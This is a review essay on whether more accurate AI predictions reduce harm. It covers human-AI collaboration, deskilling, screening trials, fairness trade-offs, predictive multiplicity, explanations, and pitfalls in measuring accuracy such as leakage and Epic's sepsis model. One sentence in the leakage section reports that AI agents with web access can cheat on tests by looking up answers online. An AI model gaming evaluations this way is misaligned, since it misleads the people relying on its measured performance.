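Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He notes that the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as different percentages. Recruiters were told that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so it is unclear whether they were reacting to the wording or the percentages. Collins thinks people barely respond to percentages in this range, and the results of Yin and colleagues support him.

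Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85% AI were right only 74% of the time, so they would have done far better by copying it. They overrode it in about 26 of every 100 applications. To end up at 74%, they must have overridden roughly 18 correct recommendations and about eight wrong ones. So many overrides are strange for people who had supposedly stopped paying attention. He advises removing recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one.

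Dell'Acqua's paper also contains a mathematical model, in which a person can either trust the machine or make an effort, C, to find the right answer for certain. If C is 0.1, she trusts the machine whenever it makes her more than 90% sure, and is sometimes wrong. She makes no mistakes with a useless machine, because she checks everything, or with a perfect one, although she checks nothing. All her mistakes occur with machines in between, so a better machine can lead to worse decisions. The model assumes that effort guarantees the correct answer, but the recruiters who worked without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this assumption is a simplification and expects the same tension in a more realistic model.

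*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

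People working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that shared the same design, people classifying birds improved from 81% to 90% accuracy with help from an AI that was 73% accurate by itself. People judging hotel reviews improved from 55% to 69%, but the AI helping them would have scored 73% by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

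Part of the meta-analysis supports the argument from fewer mistakes, although it is often cited against relying on AI accuracy. People improved most over their unaided performance when the AI was better than they were (g = 0.74), even though they wasted some of its accuracy. This comparison is between different experiments, so it does not prove that upgrading a particular AI would help its users. But there is much more evidence that users waste part of an improvement in accuracy than that the improvement makes them perform worse.

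The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most of the studies overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions were right. There was tentative evidence of better results in studies that gave this feedback. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with better results when participants also got feedback and worse results when they did not. Doctors and recruiters may get feedback late or never, particularly about the people they turned away, so the experiments may be more realistic in this respect than they seem.

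### Other things that can get worse

A system's accuracy can fall after people have come to depend on it. In a 2024 study, Spatola had participants solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it when its performance dropped. The more they had depended on it while it was accurate, the worse they did afterwards.

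Accuracy can also vary from task to task. In a 2023 experiment, 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants worked with or without GPT-4, a language model several generations older than today's. The model improved their performance by 40% on inventing products but made their answers to a business problem 23% worse. Brief training in using it made the loss larger. Buijsman thinks the consultants probably copied its answers with less independent thought.

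Buijsman also worries that if nobody can say why a system produced a wrong answer, its developers may struggle to stop it from happening again. Some errors are easy to diagnose, as when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway, but subtler ones may persist for years. A slightly less accurate system that its developers can repair might therefore do less harm in the long run. The evidence for this is thin, and Buijsman admits that current methods of explaining AI outputs have done little to improve people's decisions, apart from a few explanations tailored to the task. He adds that studies have not found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so a hospital may not have to choose between them.

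People also tend to use a system more when it is more accurate. If a program makes half as many errors per case but a hospital uses it for three times as many cases, it will make 50% more errors in total. That is still an improvement if human readers would have made even more errors on the additional cases, but it is a loss if nobody would have tested those people.

### Loss of skill

People who use an accurate system for long enough may get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Some of these are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

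*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But they did not assign patients at random, so seasonal variation or a change in which patients were examined without AI might explain part of it.

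A larger study in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
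| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount with AI. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they performed the unassisted colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. However, their study could easily have missed a small decline. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and polyps of at least 5 mm are a less well-established measure than adenomas.

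If the Polish result is right, how much it matters depends on how often doctors work without the AI. Suppose that, compared with before the AI was introduced, detection is six points higher when doctors use it and six points lower when they don't. A hospital that uses the AI for 90% of its patients would gain almost five points on average, while one that uses it for 30% would lose more than two. If the loss of skill is temporary, it would be dangerous mainly just after doctors stop using the AI, such as in the week after the system breaks down.

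### Trials that followed patients

Most of these studies measured decisions or detection. The largest test of whether AI reduces harm is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard procedure. In the AI group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

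The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers, and a good screening programme should have few of them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group (about 93 women).

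News coverage described this as a 12% reduction, as did the independent radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). That is correct for the women in the trial, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial met its goal of showing that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it did not establish that AI lowers the rate.

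The accuracy figures are more impressive. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Nobody has to weigh missed cancers against false positives here, because missed cancers became less common and false positives did not increase. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only. According to the radiologist at Science Media Centre Spain, the AI also reduced the reading workload by 44%. If the AI made radiologists less attentive, the effect was too small to cancel out the benefit.

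The gain in sensitivity looks larger than the gain for patients. Screening researchers usually calculate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. On that definition, the published figures imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it. The AI group therefore had about 80 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 70 or so women probably had tumours that would have appeared after the two years, and they may have benefited a great deal from early treatment. Others may have had tumours that grew too slowly ever to cause symptoms. For them, a correct prediction led to treatment they did not need. We don't yet know how many women belong to each group, because the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes such as deaths.

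MASAI also tested one AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. It compared AI with no AI, so it does not show that a more accurate version of the system would have helped more.

In colonoscopy, too, it is unclear whether better detection with AI improves health. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that randomised trials have consistently found more adenomas with AI, especially very small ones, but nobody knows yet whether this prevents deaths from cancer. Doctors using AI also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* warns that finding more tiny polyps may lead to overdiagnosis and more frequent follow-up examinations. Earlier research, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, did link higher adenoma detection to fewer cancers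 and deaths. That makes a benefit from AI plausible, but the extra adenomas it finds may be less dangerous than the ones a better doctor finds. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* points to large studies now under way, such as ACCEPT, that could answer the question.

### When the argument holds

A more accurate system is likely to cause less harm if people use its predictions to help the people it assesses, and if errors are the main source of harm. Among those people, it should produce no more false alarms and no more misses than a less accurate one. If either increases, someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss before calling the system safer. Its correct predictions also have to lead to something useful, such as a treatment that works better when it starts early. The argument fails when the user wants to hurt the people the system identifies.

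The remaining condition is that people decide at least as well with the new version of the system as with the old one. Developers can't check this by testing the program alone, so they need a trial with people using it. The condition doesn't apply when software acts on its own predictions, as some AI agents do, but then there may be nobody to catch the errors.

Suppose doctors used to check the moles that the old version of the melanoma program had passed, and found one of the two melanomas it had missed. If they stop checking because they trust the upgraded version, nobody will catch the one melanoma it misses, and one patient will go untreated, just as before. The developer's test would still show higher sensitivity. To discover that patients were no better off, the hospital would have to count how many came back later with a melanoma that both the program and the doctors had missed.

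## Is accuracy owed to the people the predictions are about?

A hospital can learn whether a program helps its patients as a group by counting how many return with a missed melanoma. The count doesn't show what the hospital owes each patient. Some people think a careless error wrongs the person it concerns, whatever its wider effects.

Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment-benefit fraud, including Brian Russell. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that he had to file for bankruptcy and that the state took two years to clear him. The error harmed him, but if the state owed him accuracy, it would have wronged him even if an official had deleted the flag before it harmed him.

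Institutions plausibly owe people care, which means judging them only by methods there is good reason to trust. They cannot owe everyone a correct prediction, since no program or official is always right. A doctor who studies a scan closely and still misses a tumour has not wronged her patient, but one who reports on the scan without looking at it has, even if she guesses correctly. On this view, a poor accuracy record matters because it is a sign that someone may not have taken enough care.

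### Systems that do not work

Raji and colleagues argue that debates about AI ethics too often take for granted that the technology works. A product that doesn't work, they say, has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks and should not be on the market. They collected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. Some of the systems had tasks that no program could do with the available data, such as predicting crime without an accurate record of when and where crimes happen. Others failed because of bad engineering, unforeseen conditions or false claims by sellers.

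One example began in 2014, when BBC journalists found that international students in the UK were having other people take their English exams. ETS, which ran the exams, used voice recognition to look for impostors. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The Home Office could not check these results and did not at that stage ask an expert about the voice evidence, but it began cancelling the visas of people with "invalid" tests. Experts later gave estimates of the error rate ranging from 1% to 30%. If these are estimates of the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, ETS misclassified somewhere between 340 and 10,000 tests. About 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, though only some of them won by disproving the allegation.

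Even if the true figure was 1%, the Home Office arguably wronged the honest students, because it had no idea what the figure was when it cancelled their visas. But Raji and colleagues' argument is less decisive against systems that work fairly well, and they admit they have no precise definition of a working system. A voice test that was right 99% of the time would work by most standards and would still have led to hundreds of false accusations. Deciding whether to use such a test still requires weighing its harms against its benefits.

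In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to what they call predictive optimization, in which a developer uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and an institution uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. Their objection includes some systems that work to a degree. Their eight examples include tools for deciding who gets a loan, which families to investigate for child maltreatment and which defendants to release before trial. Developers promise that these tools are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that the public has accepted the tools because of these promises, so meeting those promises is a minimum condition of legitimacy. In their view, an institution that uses a tool that fails to meet them is exercising power that the public did not knowingly give it.

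Wang and colleagues list seven common shortcomings of predictive optimization and find at least partial evidence of each in all eight of their examples. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise. In the milder abstract of the 2024 journal version, they write that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

One of the eight is COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Dressel and Farid that found COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Hardt and Kim found that models in many fields predict hardly better than a baseline that uses only a person's circumstances. If a woman has made better choices than most people in her situation,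 such a model's prediction would barely reflect them. That seems worse than an error caused by bad luck, because the institution is largely judging her by things she did not choose.

Accuracy on the wrong question does not meet the condition either. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, borrow the idea of validity from the social sciences and suggest that, before they build a tool, institutions discuss whether the task and the data suit the decision.

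The standard also depends on what is at stake. Wang and colleagues see no problem with a travel agency that predicts who will want a holiday and sends them offers, because a wrong guess does people very little harm. They expect much more of a court that detains people, since a defendant cannot take her case to a competitor.

### The human alternative

Defenders of these systems can ask what would replace them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if no available alternative, including shutting it down, would fix its flaws without causing other serious harms.

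In a hypothetical court, judges working alone would detain 120 of 1,000 defendants who would not reoffend if released, and a program would detain 80 of them. If 50 people are in both groups, the program leaves 30 people worse off, because the judges would have released them. But the court can tell those 30 that, before anyone knew whom the errors would affect, the program reduced the average risk of wrongful detention from 12% to 8%. Many people would accept this justification if the court had tested the program properly, but they would have less reason to if it had simply believed the company selling it.

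So the reply depends on evidence that the program is better, and the COMPAS study shows that it may not be. The reply also depends on what the program is compared with, because a program that does better than an unaided judge may not do better than other alternatives. According to Wang and colleagues, well-designed formulas that an official can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. A court could also help defendants turn up for their hearings instead of detaining those it expects to miss them.

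### When equally accurate models disagree

A defendant may also complain that an equally accurate program would have released her. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) study this problem, known as predictive multiplicity, in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. Models with similar overall accuracy often give different predictions for the same person, because there are many ways to make the same number of mistakes. If two models are each right about 90 of 100 applicants but wrong about different ones, they disagree about 20. A different choice by the developers, such as how to clean the data or which settings to use, might have moved an error from one person to another.

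Frohnapfel and colleagues start with the most accurate model they can find and collect others whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of it. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set. For each person, they then calculate

conflict ratio = number of models in the minority ÷ number of models in the set

The conflict ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. If 150 of 200 models would approve a woman's loan and 50 would refuse it, her ratio is 0.25. A lender can calculate the ratio for a new applicant without knowing whether she will repay.

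For most kinds of model, nobody can find the whole Rashomon set, so Frohnapfel and colleagues approximate it by training many models with different settings and on different random samples of the data. They built an artificial dataset in which half of the cases were impossible to predict. Ten thousand models trained on the same sample behaved similarly on many of these cases, which hid much of the conflict, but 200 models trained on different samples were enough for a good approximation.

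The team also trained its own decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions, to predict who would reoffend within two years, using the records of 6,907 US defendants from the COMPAS controversy. An existing algorithm can find the entire Rashomon set for small trees, and it found more than two million. The trees' predictions conflicted for 52% of the defendants. The method that needs less computation, with 500 trees, found conflicting predictions for 48%.

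A single dissenting tree out of two million is enough to put a defendant in the 52%, so the figure does not mean that half of the predictions were arbitrary. The trees were also only roughly equal, since the set included any that scored within five percentage points of the best on a measure combining accuracy and simplicity. In the team's main experiment on employment data, the margin was ten points, so a model that was 67.6% accurate counted as comparable to the best, which was 77.6% accurate. An applicant turned down by the best model has little to complain about if only much less accurate models would have accepted her, but she has a stronger complaint if her conflict ratio is close to 0.5 among models that are almost equally accurate.

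It is not obvious that a person is wronged when one model rejects her and an equally good model would have accepted her. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem by itself, but becomes one when it shuts a person out of a wide range of opportunities. Suppose half of all good models would reject a job applicant who applies to ten employers. If each employer uses its own model and the models err independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in a thousand. If all ten use the same model, the chance is one in two. Models from different companies often learn from similar data, so the real figure would probably lie in between. A defendant awaiting trial is in a worse position than the applicant, because only one court decides whether to detain her.

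Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that institutions calculate conflict ratios for everyone they assess and involve a human reviewer in the cases with high ratios. They see this as one way to meet the AI Act's requirement to report accuracy for specific persons or groups. But human reviewers may find those cases just as hard, and their decisions would then be arbitrary too. For scarce goods such as college places, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, which at least makes the arbitrariness visible. They doubt a lottery would suit bail decisions, where equal treatment matters more.

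A low conflict ratio also doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right, because all the models may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

### Groups with different base rates

Predictive multiplicity lets a developer choose the fairest of several equally accurate models. But there is a mathematical limit to how equally any model can treat groups with different base rates.

Equal statistical accuracy is not enough for fairness. A program could be 90% accurate for both men and women even if all its mistakes about men were wrongful detentions and all its mistakes about women were wrongful releases. It seems better to require the same precision (the share of alarms that are real) and the same sensitivity for both groups. In this invented example, both figures are 80% for two groups of 1,000 people:

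| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Real cases found | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| People who are not cases | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Statistical accuracy | 80% | 92% |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in group B. With a precision of 80%, there is one false alarm for every four real ones. Group A has more real cases, so it also has more false alarms, and it has fewer innocent people to share them. In general,

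false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × sensitivity

If two groups have different base rates, a program that finds some cases and raises some false alarms cannot have the same precision, sensitivity and false positive rate in both. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores. If a score is well calibrated, its average for real cases and its average for non-cases cannot both be equal across the groups unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

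A developer can equalise any one of these figures by giving up another. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5% while keeping its precision at 80%, she would have to let its sensitivity fall to 20%, so the program would find only 100 of the group's 500 real cases.

The best-known dispute over which equality matters is about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica objected that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Defenders of the tool replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Wang and colleagues point out that the unequal false positive rates were unavoidable once the developer had prioritized measures such as calibration.

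Each side has a reasonable case. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, or she will have to adjust it by race. An innocent defendant cares more about the chance of being flagged. A defender of calibration can answer that 20% is an average over people with very different records, not any one person's risk. A group with more people near the threshold will have a higher average even if the program treats people with the same record identically. But the records may differ for unjust reasons, for example because police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) stresses that accuracy is always relative to the outcome a developer has chosen to predict.

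Wang and colleagues think each measure captures something that matters morally, so no one can settle the matter by declaring one correct. They treat unequal error rates as symptoms of an injustice that usually has to be corrected outside the software. In the meantime, an institution has to choose a threshold, and the choice should probably depend on what happens to people who are flagged. False positive rates deserve the most weight if those people go to jail, because the innocent have the most to lose. If they get medical treatment, it matters more that sick people in both groups are equally likely to be found.

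Better predictions make the choice less harmful. If precision and sensitivity both rise to 95%, the false positive rates in the example fall to 5% and 1.25%. The ratio is still four to one, but far fewer innocent people are flagged. Accuracy helps fairness in that sense, but the conflict remains as long as there are false alarms.

### Does enough accuracy remove the need for reasons?

Someone refused a loan will usually want to know why, but the most accurate programs often can't provide a reason. London's defence of accurate but unexplained medical AI implies that patients would lose more from a less accurate program than from a missing explanation.

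Buijsman compares this kind of argument to John Rawls's account of imperfect procedural justice, in which a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, but a verdict can still be justified if the court consistently followed a procedure that usually works. Another philosopher, Krishnan, argued in 2020 that people don't need explanations to detect discrimination either, because anyone with access to the outcomes can compare them across groups. The comparison would reveal the gap between groups A and B, although people would still have to decide whether it was unfair.

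The procedural reply is that people are owed more than a good chance of the right outcome. Meyerson and Mackenzie, whom Buijsman quotes, hold that defendants should have an opportunity to be heard even when the court could reach the right result without hearing them. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for themselves, by planning around the rules and challenging mistakes afterwards. Lazar adds that those who use AI to exercise power over others must justify doing so to them, even if they do it for the common good.

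*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) defines legitimacy by the justification given, which must convince the people involved and come from actively seeking as many different counterarguments as possible. The definition doesn't mention accuracy, and by this standard a very accurate tool would be illegitimate if its developer hid the assumptions behind it.

The procedural reply seems stronger for loans than for medical scans. A borrower who learns that the lender counted an old debt twice can dispute it, whereas a patient can rarely dispute the shape of a shadow on an X-ray. Chan nevertheless argues that respecting a patient's autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis. An institution may also be able to give people some of what they want without explaining the model's inner workings, by publishing the system's purpose, its error rates and how well its appeals process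 works. Buijsman thinks this would help people challenge the system as a whole, but not a decision about their own case.

Buijsman also has a reply for people who care only about results, which is that users often fail to catch the mistakes of a system they do not understand, and that people who know the reasons for a decision can help correct it afterwards. Suppose an opaque program makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 loan decisions, and an explainable one makes 100, of which 60 are wrongful refusals. If 40 of the wrongly refused applicants see what went wrong and appeal successfully, only 60 mistakes remain, so the program that was less accurate at first ends up with fewer mistakes. Applicants who were wrongly approved will not appeal, so this works only for errors that people have a reason to contest.

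In some real cases, people could not correct errors. In the Netherlands, an algorithm introduced in 2013 led to false accusations of welfare fraud against 30,000 parents. According to Wang and colleagues, many of the decisions rested on incorrect data, and the parents had no way to challenge them. In Idaho, people with developmental disabilities suddenly lost part of their Medicaid assistance because of a formula that the state called a trade secret. Raji and colleagues report that a court ordered the state to disclose the formula, and that its developers had discarded two-thirds of their records because they contained errors and data that made no sense. Officials who heard appeals felt they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula's results. These cases show how much damage a lack of recourse can do, but neither system was known to be accurate, so they do not directly refute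 London.

Buijsman accepts two limits to his argument. If an opaque system still leads to better results after counting the problems it creates for oversight and appeals, there is no outcome-based reason to reject it. Current methods of explaining AI are too weak to meet a strict requirement for explanations, so enforcing one would mean giving up AI in high-risk settings.

His solution is to require an explanation of the decision rather than of the AI. One health insurer used a program that approved straightforward claims automatically and sent the rest to employees, who assessed them without its help. Everyone whose claim was refused could therefore get reasons from a person. In a project on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the AI suggested possible diagnoses and useful tests, and doctors based the final diagnosis on test results they understood.

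This arrangement works well when nobody wants to contest the program's own decisions. It would be harder to apply to college admissions, where each automatic acceptance leaves one fewer place for other applicants. It also requires the institution to pay for human judgement in every refusal. Wang and colleagues found that none of their eight systems gave people a satisfactory way to contest a decision, and they suspect that cost is the reason. Letting people see their data, understand the decision and have someone review it uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.

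## How do developers measure accuracy, and who checks it?

The Home Office cancelled students' visas without knowing how often the voice test was wrong. To avoid this mistake, an institution needs an accuracy figure it can trust, which depends on how the system was tested. Testers usually try a system on cases that were not used to build it, then at another site and on later data, then group by group, and they keep checking it after release. Any of these steps can go wrong, which often makes the score too high.

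### Splitting the data

A developer with 10,000 labelled photographs of moles might put 6,000 in a training set, 2,000 in a validation set and 2,000 in a test set. The program learns from the training set. The developer tunes it on the validation set by trying different versions and settings and keeping whichever does best. She then scores the final version once on the test set. A program can do well on its training photographs by memorising them, so she needs new photographs to estimate how it will do with new patients.

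How developers split data into training and test sets can distort measured accuracy. If some photographs of a patient go into the training set and others into the test set, the program may do well because it was trained on images of her skin. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest splitting by patient instead, although this makes it harder to balance the sets on other factors, such as the camera used.

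A developer who uses the test set to choose between versions tends to overestimate the winner's accuracy. Suppose she has ten versions that are all 80% accurate. On a test of 100 cases, chance typically moves each score by about four percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average. With 10,000 test cases, it would score about 80.6%. Choosing on the validation set avoids the problem, because the winner is then tested on cases that played no part in the choice. But if the developer dislikes the final score, goes back to tuning and tests again, she is using the test set as a second validation set, and the new score may be inflated too.

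*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect of such mistakes by running a correct test and a faulty one on the same data, across up to 2,047 datasets, and comparing their AUROC scores. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfectly separating the two classes.

| Mistake | Average inflation of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Using the test data when rescaling or encoding the inputs | under 0.005 |
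| Using the test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Choosing the model with the best test score | 0.040 |
| Repeating the training with ten random starting points and reporting the best | 0.045 |

The mistake in the top row made almost no difference, although textbooks warn about it most. The two mistakes in the bottom rows inflated the score in 92% of datasets. Half of the datasets had fewer than about 1,900 cases, and the advantage from picking a lucky starting point disappeared by 5,000 cases. The study is a preprint by a single author. All of its data was tabular, so the ranking may be different for photographs or text.

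Developers with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train the model on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been the test set. The five scores are not independent, because the training sets overlap. Roth found that the 95% confidence intervals researchers usually calculate from these scores contained the right value only 55% of the time.

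### Leakage

Letting test data influence training is one form of data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage more broadly as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that comes from how someone collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship won't hold when people use the system, so the test score is usually too high.

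"Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science" distinguishes eight types of data leakage, which are errors that can make a model seem more accurate than it is. Four are failures to keep training and test data apart, such as having no test set or leaving duplicates in the data. The fifth is giving the model information it should not have. For example, researchers in one study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it, which made the task trivial. In the other three, the test cases don't represent the cases the researchers make claims about. The model may have trained on data from after the events it has to predict, the same patients may appear in both sets, or the researchers may have tested only some kinds of cases. An autism study, for example, left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

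Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews of research in 17 fields. Every review had found leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. An updated count, which Roth cites, reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. These counts do not show what share of all papers is affected. Kapoor and Narayanan treat theirs as a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

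Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of these results depended on leakage. With the errors corrected, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression.

A developer can also inherit leakage from a public dataset. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that every image dataset examined had some images in both its training and test sets, with up to 10% leakage. If a model is 80% accurate on new images and gets all of the repeated ones right, 10% leakage would raise its score to 82%. That error is small for most buyers, but it could easily change which of two competing models scores higher. Rabanser and colleagues mention that AI agents with web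 access can cheat more simply, by looking up the answers online.

### How many cases a claim needs

A clean test can still be too small. The melanoma program in the earlier example found 18 of 20 melanomas, a sensitivity of 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the program might miss almost a third of melanomas. The upgraded version found 19 of 20, with an interval of 76% to 99%. Twenty melanomas are too few to show whether the upgrade helped.

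| Melanomas in the test | Found | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 89% to 91% |

For larger samples, the margin on either side is roughly

margin = 2 × √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of real cases]

To halve the margin of error, a developer needs four times as many people with melanoma. At a base rate of 0.2%, finding 200 melanomas means examining about 100,000 people. Developers can save effort by collecting melanomas from specialist clinics, but those may be easier or harder to recognise than the ones in the general population. The share of alarms that are correct will also look much too high unless the developer recalculates it for the general population's lower base rate.

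Claims about very rare errors, like the one Pieces made about hallucinations, need even more data. If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 cases without an error, because a system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in that many cases. If the testers find one error, they need about 47,000 cases in total.

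The calculation assumes that test cases are independent. Thirty thousand photographs of 3,000 patients contain less information than photographs of 30,000 patients, because a program that misreads one picture of a mole will probably misread another picture of the same mole. The calculation also accounts only for chance, not for leakage or for differences between the test patients and the people who will use the program.

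### Testing at another hospital

In external validation, researchers test a system on data from a place that did not supply the training data, to find out whether it works elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study in which models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital failed to generalise to images from another, because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways.

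A well-known external validation of a medical AI system tested a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Epic Systems released the model in 2018 as part of its patient-record software, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

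Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At the alert threshold the hospital was using, sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83% and 12% of alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, so these figures imply that the model flagged about 840 of them, missed about 1,700 and raised roughly 6,100 false alarms.

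In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic's definition was based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients. The model also used whether a patient was receiving antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model's high score could partly reflect their suspicions, much like that of the model that predicted high blood pressure from the drugs used to treat it.

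Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external validations of the original model.

### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can tune it on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). To compare the sites on the same basis, they set each site's alert threshold at the risk score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

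| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
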